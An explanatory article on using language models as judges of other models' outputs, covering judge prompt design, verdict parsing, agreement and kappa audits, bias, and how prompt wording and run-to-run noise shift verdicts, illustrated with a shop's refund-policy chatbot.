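# Choosing a judge prompt and guarding against bias when language models grade other models

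## What a language-model judge is and how its verdicts can go wrong

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades the output of another system, usually also a language model. A developer sends the judge an output with written instructions, called the judge prompt, and gets back a verdict, which may be pass or fail, a number on a scale, or a choice between two candidates. Developers add up the verdicts on many outputs to get a score, which they use to compare versions of a product and decide what to release. Changing the wording of the judge prompt can change the verdicts and therefore the score.

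Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about refunds and wants to know how often it states the refund policy correctly. The chatbot sends several thousand replies a week, too many for staff to read. A script could search each reply for the phrase "30 days", but it would also pass a reply that says the shop gives no refunds, even within 30 days.

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe the same choice more generally. Expert graders take context into account, but they are expensive and not always consistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are fast and repeatable but often miss meaning. A language-model judge picks up some of the meaning an expert would, at a cost closer to that of a metric. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating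 advanced AI, calls automated evaluations, often with a language model as the grader, "increasingly central" to how organisations compare AI capabilities. It cites scale and consistency as their advantages. Product teams have also adopted model graders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, switched to them from manual grading. Descript's product team defined the criteria, and people still calibrate the graders periodically.

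Word matching is sometimes good enough for ranking models. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had various judges mark nine models' trivia answers against reference answers. A check for whether each answer contained a reference answer ranked the models almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On individual answers, it agreed with humans much less than the best judges did. But trivia answers are only a few words long, and an explanation of a refund policy can be right or wrong in too many phrasings for word matching to catch.

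Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice and gave it its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

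### From outputs to a score

A judging pipeline starts with a collection of outputs, here the assistant's replies to 200 customer questions. A program copies each question and its reply into a template, producing 200 judge prompts that differ only in the material to grade. The judge answers each prompt with text. The program then parses that text to extract the verdict and counts the passes.

Gu and colleagues write the core of this process as

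E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the output to grade, C is the context around it (mostly the template), ⊕ joins the two, P is the judge model and E is the evaluation it generates. P is a probability distribution over texts, so the same x and C can yield different verdicts on different runs. And since C enters the formula alongside x, a new wording can change a verdict while the reply stays exactly as it was.

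The way a program extracts verdicts from the judge's text can change the score, even when the verdicts stay the same. Unless the prompt specifies a format, a judge may write "Response 1 is better" for one item and "The better one is response 1" for the next, and a simple extraction rule will recognize only one of them. Suppose the judge passes 168 of the shop's 200 replies, but the program cannot parse ten of those verdicts. The correct score is 84%. A program that drops unreadable verdicts will report 158 out of 190, or 83%, and one that counts them as fails will report 79%.

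A stricter answer format makes unreadable verdicts less common. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, required every verdict as a field in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Some systems go further and, as the judge writes, block any word that would break the required format. According to Gu and colleagues, this guarantees a readable verdict but can lower the quality of the output. Teams should log parsing failures whichever method they choose. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts whether a verdict can be parsed, and what the system does when it can't, as part of a judge's reliability, alongside accuracy and bias.

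### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt for the shop could look like this. The program fills in the words in curly brackets.

```
CRITERION
Does the support assistant's reply state the shop's refund
policy correctly?

Under this rubric, a reply passes if everything it says about refunds agrees with the policy and it includes every part of the policy that the customer's question depends on. It fails if it contradicts the policy or leaves out any such part. Tone, length and formatting do not count.

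EXAMPLE
A customer asks about a jacket bought in the sale. A reply that promises a refund within 30 days is a FAIL, because sale items can only be exchanged.

MATERIAL TO GRADE
Refund policy: Customers can return an item within 30 days of
delivery for a full refund. Sale items can be exchanged but not
refunded.
Text of the question: {question}
Text of the reply: {reply}

ANSWER FORMAT
Give your reason in one sentence. Then write PASS or FAIL alone
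on the last line.
```

The criterion is the question the judge has to answer, and this one covers a single property. The default MT-Bench prompt for comparing answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail but asks for one overall verdict, so the judge has to decide how much weight to give each.

The rubric defines what counts as passing, which matters most for borderline answers. A reply that gives the 30-day limit but leaves out the rule on sale items is fine for a customer with a full-price kettle and wrong for one with a sale jacket. Incomplete answers like this were hard for the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested. GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the answer. The human graders had a written rule that incomplete answers are incorrect. The short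 judge template printed in the paper has no such rule, so some of those errors may be due to the missing instruction more than to a weakness of the model.

Examples show the judge how the rubric applies to a case. The material to grade is everything the judge needs to see, including the policy itself here. The answer format lets a parser extract the verdict, and it also determines whether the judge writes out a reason before giving one.

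A judge may not follow the rubric's line about tone, length and formatting. The MT-Bench prompt also included an instruction to ignore the order of the two answers, but GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time on a deliberately hard set of near-identical answers.

### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based judging

The shop's prompt is pointwise, meaning the judge grades one reply on its own. In pairwise judging, it compares two replies to the same question and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. Gu and colleagues cite work in which pairwise verdicts match human ones more closely than scores do. This is plausible, since small differences are easier to see side by side. Zheng and colleagues add that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

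In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing six versions of the assistant takes 15 pairings per question and comparing twelve takes 66. Pairwise judging also gives no absolute standard. If both replies misstate the refund policy, one can still win unless the format allows a verdict of "both bad". A shop that needs to know how often customers get wrong information should therefore grade pointwise.

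Either form can be reference-based, which means that the prompt supplies a correct answer or a source to check against. In the shop's prompt, the reference is the refund policy. Without it, the judge would have to rely on what shops usually do, and a reply with the wrong time limit could look reasonable. Zheng and colleagues measured the benefit of a reference on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, on its own, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20. The test was small and the model is old, but it is fairly clear that GPT-4 could solve some of these problems and went wrong when it read someone else's wrong solution first.

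### Stability, freedom from bias, and validity

A judge is stable if it returns the same verdict each time it receives an identical prompt. It is unbiased if features that should not count, such as order, length or formatting, do not push its verdicts in one direction. It is valid to the degree that its verdicts match the judgment they are meant to stand for. In the shop's case, that is the judgment of a person who knows the refund policy.

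Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, ground these distinctions in measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences. In this framework, random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, reduces reliability, while systematic error, or bias, reduces validity. Freedom from bias is therefore one component of validity, but it is useful to treat it separately because it has its own test. A team can check stability by running the judge twice, and can check many biases by editing a reply's surface features and seeing whether the verdict changes. Checking validity usually requires people to label outputs, which may partly explain why, as Chehbouni and colleagues observe, research has concentrated on consistency and left validity relatively unexplored.

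A judge that passes every reply is perfectly consistent and unaffected by padding or formatting, but it never catches a wrong reply. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this fault in seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers edited some claims only in style and changed how much others claimed. Human annotators confirmed that the second kind of edit changed the correct verdict. At settings chosen so that the judges ignored at least 90% of the style edits, verdicts correctly stayed the same under 94.5% of them, but they changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Overclaiming in science is subtle, and a judge given the refund policy would probably be better at noticing that "30 days" in a correct reply had become "90 days", but a test containing only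 harmless edits could not show whether it is.

A stable judge can also be strongly biased. A pairwise judge that always picks the answer shown first will give the same verdict every time the same prompt is repeated. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that partly fit this pattern. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Each pair was shown in both orders, so the answer in first position should have won half the time. With Qwen 3 8B, its share of wins differed from half by 19 percentage points, the largest gap of any judge. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency across the two orders from 65% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

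A coin toss is unbiased but neither valid nor stable. A more realistic unstable judge makes random errors on 10% of items, and the items differ on each run. It matches the human verdict 90% of the time, which many teams would accept, but two of its runs will disagree on 18% of items (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would remove most of these errors. Another judge might get the same 10% of items wrong on every run. It would be equally valid and perfectly stable, but a majority vote would not correct any of its errors.

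Validity on a particular set of items can even hide a bias. Suppose the assistant's correct replies are long because they quote the policy, and its wrong ones are short. A judge that favours long replies will match the human labels well until someone instructs the assistant to be brief. Chen and colleagues found that public test sets have this problem. In MT-Bench, predictors that used only the surface form of the answers, not their merits, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes. A judge that matched sound human verdicts on every possible item and every run would also have to be stable and unbiased, but no real judge comes close to that.

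The human standard can also be faulty. Chehbouni and colleagues examined several papers that used SummEval, a set of summaries that people had rated for qualities such as fluency. One paper gave its judge no definition of fluency, another invented one, and the papers' rating scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100, although the human raters had used 1–5. Agreement between such a judge and the human raters is hard to interpret because they weren't given the same task.

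### The audit table

To find out how valid its judge is, the shop has people label the 200 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. They pass 160 and fail 40. The judge passes 152 of the 160 good replies and fails 24 of the 40 bad ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Humans fail | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the judge and humans give the same verdict, here (152 + 24) / 200 = 0.88. That is only 0.08 higher than the agreement of a judge that always says "pass", which would be right on all 160 good replies and so reach 160 / 200 = 0.80.

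Two further rates measure the two kinds of error separately. The true positive rate is the share of truly passing outputs that the judge passes, 152 / 160 = 0.95. The true negative rate is the share of truly failing outputs that it fails, 24 / 40 = 0.60. The shop's judge is good at recognising correct replies, but it misses two in five of the wrong ones, which the shop built it to find. For the judge that always passes, the rates are 1 and 0.

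Cohen's kappa condenses the table into one number that discounts the agreement chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and humans kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. Humans pass 80% of replies and the judge passes 84%, so both would pass a reply by chance with probability 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672, and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032. Adding these gives p_e = 0.704, so κ = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. For the judge that always passes, p_o and p_e are both 0.80, so κ is 0.

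Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with Scott's pi, which has the same formula but computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled pass rate. They object that kappa uses each rater's own pass rate, and so does not fully penalise a judge for being more lenient than the humans, which an audit ought to detect. The shop's judge scores 0.59 on both measures. The judge that always passes has a pi of −0.11.

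Agreement and kappa depend on the mix of good and bad replies. If the assistant improved until humans passed 180 of 200 replies, and the judge kept its true positive rate of 0.95 and true negative rate of 0.60, agreement would rise to 0.915 while kappa would fall to 0.54. The true positive and true negative rates do not depend on the mix.

Published comparisons of agreement and kappa can also mislead if the two were computed on different items. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, their best judge on MT-Bench by kappa, reached an agreement of 0.849 but a kappa of only 0.511, and they attribute the gap to chance. But their agreement figure leaves out the items that humans called ties, and their kappa apparently includes them. Correcting for chance agreement of one third, the baseline they cite, would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the remaining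 gap. In 2023, counting them lowered GPT-4's agreement with humans from 85% to 66%.

The shop will mostly look at the score, which is 168 / 200 = 84% from the judge and 80% from the humans. The judge made 24 mistakes, but the 8 good replies it failed offset 8 of the 16 bad replies it passed. If all 24 mistakes had been in the same direction, the score would have been off by 12 points, with the same agreement of 0.88. Even the best judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, on much simpler material, gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores.

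## Sensitivity to wording, and how to tell it from random noise

The shop's criterion is "Does the support assistant's reply state the shop's refund policy correctly?" Suppose the team changes it to "Does the support assistant's reply give the shop's refund policy accurately?", leaves the rest of the judge prompt alone and grades the same 200 replies again. Twenty verdicts change. The new wording may not have caused all twenty changes, because a judge sometimes gives different verdicts when it receives the same prompt twice.

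To separate the effect of wording from random noise, the shop has to run each wording twice. Say the judge gives the same verdict on both runs for 194 of 200 replies under the old wording and 190 under the new one, an average of 96%. Between the two wordings, its verdicts match on 180 replies, or 90%. Wording sensitivity is the agreement between wordings minus the average agreement between runs of the same wording, here 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06. Of the 20 verdicts that changed between wordings, noise alone would account for about eight, and the new wording added about twelve.

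*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a test in which a judge, Qwen3.5-397B, graded 300 conversations twice, the second time with a prompt that asked for a different output format and for reasons before the verdict. Of the 299 conversations with valid verdicts both times, 275 (92%) received the same verdict. The paper attributes the other 8% to noise on ambiguous conversations, since no single type of change dominated. That may be correct, but the test compared only one run of each prompt, so it can't separate noise from the effect of the new prompt. If repeated runs of the original prompt also agreed 92% of the time, the new prompt made no difference, whereas if they agreed 99% of the time, it lowered agreement by seven points.

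### The JudgeSense measure

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied the subtraction to 25 judges. Their Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS, is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings:

JSS(j, t) = (1 / |P_t|) Σ δ(j(p), j(p′))

Here j is the judge, t is the task and P_t is the task's set of prompt pairs. Each pair (p, p′) presents the same item under two wordings, and δ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. For fact-checking, one wording is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

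The researchers also sent each prompt a second time, unchanged, and calculated the same share for these repeats. Writing JSS_para for agreement across wordings and JSS_rep for agreement across repeats, wording sensitivity is

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

A negative value means that rewording a prompt costs more agreement than repeating it.

In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 under two prompt wordings. It gave 198 of them the same rating under both, so its JSS_para was 0.792. Its JSS_rep was 0.998, a difference of −0.206 (95% confidence interval −0.258 to −0.154). Haiku almost never changed a rating when the prompt stayed the same, so a team that only reran its prompt would have thought this judge extremely reliable, but it changed about one in five ratings when the wording changed.

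The measure doesn't use human labels, so even a judge with a perfect JSS of 1 may not be valid.

### How much agreement rewording costs

The benchmark has 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Mean ΔJSS | Loss above 0.02 after clustering? |
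|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Accuracy of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | −0.057 | Yes |
| Better of two responses | 130 | A or B | −0.045 | Not established |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | −0.034 | Not established |

For the last column, Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. They also clustered the 25 judges by the company that trained them when calculating uncertainty, because judges from the same company are not independent evidence. Seven are Qwen models from Alibaba, which share training data and methods, so if one is sensitive to a phrase, the others may well be too. With clustering, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy cleared the threshold, and preference narrowly missed, though all four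 losses still differed from zero. Without clustering, the standard errors would have been 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller and all four losses would have cleared the threshold.

The averages are a poor guide to any one judge. Among judges with a usable baseline, the loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size didn't explain the differences within Qwen3, the only family that allowed a comparison. Its models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factual accuracy, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance. Three sizes from one family can't rule out a trend elsewhere, but a team shouldn't assume that a bigger judge will be steadier.

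More than half of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as high and everything else as low, the mean loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, and the average judge's loss shrank by 58.6%. Coherence was still the most sensitive task, but its loss was about 1.3 times that of factual accuracy instead of three times. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point. This matters for the choice of scale, but a coarser scale doesn't necessarily make a judge more certain of its ratings. It has fewer boundaries for a rating to cross, so it may just hide some of the changes.

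The shop's task most resembles checking the accuracy of a statement, where rewording changed about one verdict in 18 beyond noise. But the instructions in JudgeSense are only a sentence or two long, with no rubric, example or reference. A rubric that spells out what passes may make the wording of the criterion matter less, although this benchmark doesn't test that. The shop's own estimate of −0.06 is also imprecise. For two judges with the same estimate on 250 statements, the 95% intervals extended three to four points either side.

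Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tried five wordings of each judge prompt on five models and 12 datasets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt, but across five different wordings it averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by judge type and 0.24 in its overall summary. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so the instructions can't account for most of the drop.

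Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from looser paraphrasing. One of Subasic and colleagues' prompts asks whether a response is "understandable", and its counterpart asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy response could pass the first and fail the second. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Negated questions and rewritten safety policies change the task more obviously and need a different test. The type of task also mattered. Kappa averaged 0.69 for judges that checked an answer against supplied evidence, but 0.28 for open-ended ratings of quality. This is mildly encouraging for the shop, whose judge is given the refund policy.

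### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review. Its flaws are easy to repeat in a home-made test.

- It had 75 items typed directly into the source code, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks.
- In every pairwise item the correct candidate came first. A judge that always answered "A" looked both perfectly accurate and perfectly stable.
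- One wording of the factual task asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other wordings. A judge that answered both versions correctly counted as inconsistent.

With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge matter about equally to stability. The researchers retracted the first version's conclusion that the task matters more, which was based on three judges from one company.

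Their rebuilt version initially had faults too, including a rotation of wordings that happened to line up with the correct answers. They found these faults by checking how well a judge could score without understanding the responses, for example by always picking the longer one. The judges still include no OpenAI models, and nobody has independently checked that the two wordings in each of the 40 instruction pairs call for the same judgment. An automated audit confirmed that both wordings call for the same labels in the same direction, which catches reversed questions but not a subtle shift in standard.

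### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

On coherence, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost less agreement than Haiku when the wording changed (ΔJSS of −0.054 against −0.206). But it gave the same rating under two wordings only 62% of the time, compared with 79% for Haiku. DeepSeek's loss was small because it gave the same rating only 67% of the time even when the prompts were identical.

The arithmetic for a single reply shows how this happens. Let p be the chance that the judge passes the reply under the old wording, and q the chance under the new one. Two runs of the old wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two runs of the new wording agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². One run of each agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat probabilities from the last one leaves

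expected ΔJSS = −(p − q)²

For a judge with no randomness, p and q are each 0 or 1, so a reply whose verdict changes with the wording contributes −1. With a noisy judge, the new wording might lower a reply's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.4. The more likely verdict still changes from pass to fail, but the reply contributes only −0.04.

Zero is also a weak standard because, under the formula, any difference between p and q makes the expected value negative. With enough data, almost every judge would show a statistically significant effect. The size of the loss is more informative, so the 0.02 threshold is useful even though the researchers set it late.

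In a discarded pilot of JudgeSense, a misconfigured setting lowered agreement on repeats to 0.864, and the entire effect of wording disappeared. JudgeSense therefore does not interpret ΔJSS where a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. Without this exclusion, the paper's largest result, the mean loss on coherence, would be smaller, at 0.158. The overall conclusions hold either way.

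The software around a judge can have a similar effect. The researchers ran Haiku again through an agent harness, a program that lets a model work through a task in steps. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but its agreement on repeats of the same wording fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured loss (ΔJSS), which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although Haiku had become much less consistent. Across the four tasks, the loss shrank by 40% to 86%. The harness sent fifty items at a time and offered no control over temperature, so the comparison doesn't show which change made Haiku less consistent. A team should measure its judge in the setup it will use, and check agreement on repeats before interpreting a small ΔJSS.

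### Repeating the identical prompt

How large the noise baseline is depends heavily on the judge, its temperature and the closeness of the cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate for a question is the share of trials that went against the majority:

FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

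where N is the number of trials and the n's count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie. If 43 of 50 trials favour answer A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. Two single runs on such a question will disagree more often than that, 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were near the mean. Fourteen averaged 2.9% and the other fifteen averaged 23.6%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday grading, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and ran the judges at a temperature of 1. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position rather than noise. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

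Temperature also made a large difference in the Prompt Lottery experiments. When Subasic and colleagues repeated an identical prompt at a temperature close to zero, they got a kappa of 0.89. At 0.7 they got 0.39, about as low as the 0.40 they had found across different wordings. Someone who compared two wordings at that temperature without repeats could easily mistake random noise for an effect of the prompt.

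A judge can give different verdicts on the same item even at temperature zero with a fixed model version. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges under these settings, ten times each on up to three public benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that compare pairs of answers, the chance that two runs disagreed about an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, it was 4.9% on Arena-Hard. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on only 12.5% of the comparisons there, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Earlier work attributes such variation to how cloud services batch requests and distribute them across hardware, though Ayyagari didn't test the causes.

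All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari didn't disable caching, where the provider returns a stored answer instead of running the model again. The true flip rates may therefore be higher, and caching could explain part of the difference between judges. Still, Haiku was also highly repeatable in JudgeSense, where rewording lowered its score on coherence by 0.206. A low flip rate on repeats is a good baseline, but it doesn't predict how a judge will respond to a new wording.

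### Repeated voting

To find out how many trials a majority vote needs before it settles, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 trials and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, samples of three matched about 90% of the time, and samples of eleven matched 95% of the time. On the fifteen unstable questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

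The number of votes varies so much because the closer the judge is to an even split, the more votes it takes to get a stable majority. If the judge gives its usual verdict on a reply 80% of the time, the majority of three votes will match that verdict 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. If that figure is only 55%, the majority of eleven votes will match the usual verdict just 63% of the time. Yagubyan suggests a first round of 5 to 10 votes to find the borderline cases, then 20 to 50 votes on those. The shop would probably do better to send the borderline replies to a person, because a nearly even split suggests that the reply or the rubric is ambiguous.

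Collecting more votes under one wording gives a more reliable estimate of the judge's usual verdict under that wording, but it doesn't remove the wording's effect. Yagubyan tested this on ten questions with a second prompt that framed the task differently and added step-by-step instructions. With 20 trials per prompt, the majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these differences may not be due to the second prompt, because on close questions the majority of 20 trials can change when the same prompt is rerun.

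To average out the effect of wording, a team has to run the judge with several wordings and take a vote. Subasic and colleagues propose this, but running all five of their wordings on every item costs five times as much as using a single prompt. They also propose a selective version that costs about twice as much as a single prompt and keeps 86% of the gain in robustness. Voting can't correct a mistake that all the wordings share.

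### The argument that prompt sensitivity is an artifact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models is an artifact of how researchers score them, and that using a judge removes it. The argument concerns the models being graded, and has five steps:

1. Earlier studies found that rewording a benchmark's questions can change a model's measured accuracy a great deal, and can even reverse the ranking of models.
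2. Those studies typically scored answers mechanically. They extracted an answer in a fixed format, or compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options.
3. Mechanical scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form, and a reworded question often changes the form of the answer.
4. A judge can recognise a correct answer in many forms. If mechanical scoring causes the variation, a judge should remove most of it.
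5. Judges do remove most of it, and human graders agree with their verdicts. Most of the reported sensitivity therefore comes from the scoring.

The experiments, which covered seven models and six benchmarks with 12 wordings each, support this well. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma 2's measured accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across wordings under mechanical scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, and the average rank correlation between wordings for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human graders marked 600 answers per benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed with the judge's, with an overall kappa of 0.92.

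Results on the mathematics benchmark MATH support the third step in particular. Its mechanical scorer already recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were almost as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965. But the models themselves are still somewhat sensitive to wording. Human graders found that the answers to 73% of questions were either all right or all wrong across the 12 wordings. For the other 27%, the wording changed whether the model answered correctly.

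Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the tested models but kept the judge prompt fixed for each benchmark, so their results don't show that a judge is insensitive to its own prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that even if a judge absorbs a benchmark's prompt sensitivity, researchers still have to measure the judge's own. All 25 of their judges were sensitive to the wording of the judge prompt on at least one task.

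A judge can also appear sensitive to wording because the program that reads its verdicts fails to parse them, which explains one of the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared passages for relevance, about 33% of its outputs were unreadable under one set of wordings and 12% under the other, so the researchers don't treat its loss on that task as evidence about wording. Unreadable outputs can't explain the largest effect, which was on coherence, because fewer than 1% of outputs on that task were unreadable for any judge.

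The two findings are consistent if the effect of wording depends on the difficulty of the judge's task. Hua and colleagues gave their judge a correct answer and asked only whether the model's answer matched it. Two different judge models produced nearly identical accuracy figures on ARC-Challenge, which suggests there was little room for judgment. Rating coherence from 1 to 5 leaves a lot of room for judgment. Checking a reply against a refund policy falls in between, so the shop can't use either study's estimate as its own.

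### Whether flips cancel in the average

Run-to-run noise mostly cancels out in an overall score, so a team that only wants that score can reasonably accept some unstable verdicts from this source. Nothing distinguishes the first run of a prompt from the second, so a flip between them is equally likely to go either way. The eight flips that noise produces among the shop's 200 replies would typically move the score by about 1.4 percentage points (√8 / 200). With 2,000 replies and eighty flips, the score would typically move by less than half a point.

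Flips caused by wording can lean in one direction. Suppose 16 of the shop's 20 flips went from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass. The score would fall from 84% to 78%, and grading more replies would not shrink that difference. Noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. A team can check for such a lean by counting the flips in each direction among verdicts it already has.

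In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer some support for the hopeful view. At the bank Wells Fargo, they built Jury-on-Demand, which picks a panel of judges for each item. When they removed the list of valid scores from the judge prompt, about 30% of scores moved by one point. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also checked whether each score matched the human one. In 439 of 495 cases (89%), either both prompts produced a matching score or neither did. They conclude that the system is highly robust to prompt changes.

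Li and colleagues don't report rerunning the original prompt, so some of the 30% may be noise. The 439 cases counted as stable include any in which the score moved from one wrong value to another. Overall agreement with humans could change only through the other 56 cases, in which just one of the two scores matched the human score. If 28 gained a match and 28 lost one, agreement stayed the same. If all 56 changed in the same direction, it moved by 11 percentage points. The flips may therefore have cancelled out, but the test doesn't establish that they did.

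A steady average can hide many changed verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the default judge setup for Arena-Hard moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Switching to a setup that asks only for a label changed the outcome on a further 28.2% of prompts, though the setups differ in more than wording. These changes matter whenever someone uses the individual verdicts, for example if the shop writes to each customer whose reply failed.

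Rankings seem more stable than individual verdicts. In Ayyagari's reruns, each judge put the same model first every time, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. The middle of the ranking was less stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on Arena-Hard, the set of top three models differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. The benchmark also had too few prompts to separate many neighbouring models, even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

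*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared three judge prompts for scoring solutions to research-level mathematics problems, including one that used a 0–7 scale and one that asked only whether a solution was correct. When scores were averaged over 64 calls per solution, the rankings from the different prompts correlated above 0.9, although the prompts changed the scale of the scores.

Absolute scores are much less stable. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) compares five systems that store information for AI agents, using judge prompts from three projects. The bottom three places were the same under every prompt, but one system, Nemori, scored 0.602 under one prompt and 0.781 under another, and it came first only under its own project's prompt. The prompts probably differ in strictness as well as wording. The shop is more vulnerable to these shifts because it wants to know how often its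 assistant is right, not just which version is better. If it releases a new version only when at least 80% of replies pass, the assistant would qualify under the old wording, at 84%, but fail under the new wording, at 78%.

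## Rewordings that change the question

When the shop replaced "correctly" with "accurately", about twelve more verdicts changed than noise would explain. Those flips count against the judge only if the two words mean the same thing, which they nearly do. If the team had also deleted the rule about incomplete replies, twelve flips from fail to pass might have been right, and a judge that kept all its old verdicts would have been wrong. The team has to decide whether the question changed before it can call a flip an error.

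### When two prompts mean the same

Two judge prompts are semantically equivalent if a careful person would reach the same verdict with either one on every possible reply. Agreement on a sample of 200 replies isn't enough, because two different rules may lead to different verdicts only on a kind of reply that the sample lacks. The table shows five ways to reword the shop's prompt.

| Kind | Reworded text | Correct effect on verdicts |
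|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | A reply passes if all its statements about refunds match the policy and it covers every part of the policy on which the customer's question depends. | None |
| Negated | Does the support assistant's reply fail to state the shop's refund policy correctly? | None, provided that "yes" now counts as a fail |
| Stricter | A reply passes if everything it says about refunds agrees with the policy and it includes every part of the policy, whatever the customer asked. | Some passes become fails |
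| More lenient | A reply passes if everything it says about refunds agrees with the policy. | Some fails become passes |
| Reordered | Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Customers can return any other item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. | None |

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, break equivalence down into six properties that a rewording has to preserve:

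- the force of the rule ("must" or "should")
- the behaviour it covers
- its exceptions
- who has to justify an exception
- the default verdict in case of doubt
- how serious a fault has to be before it counts

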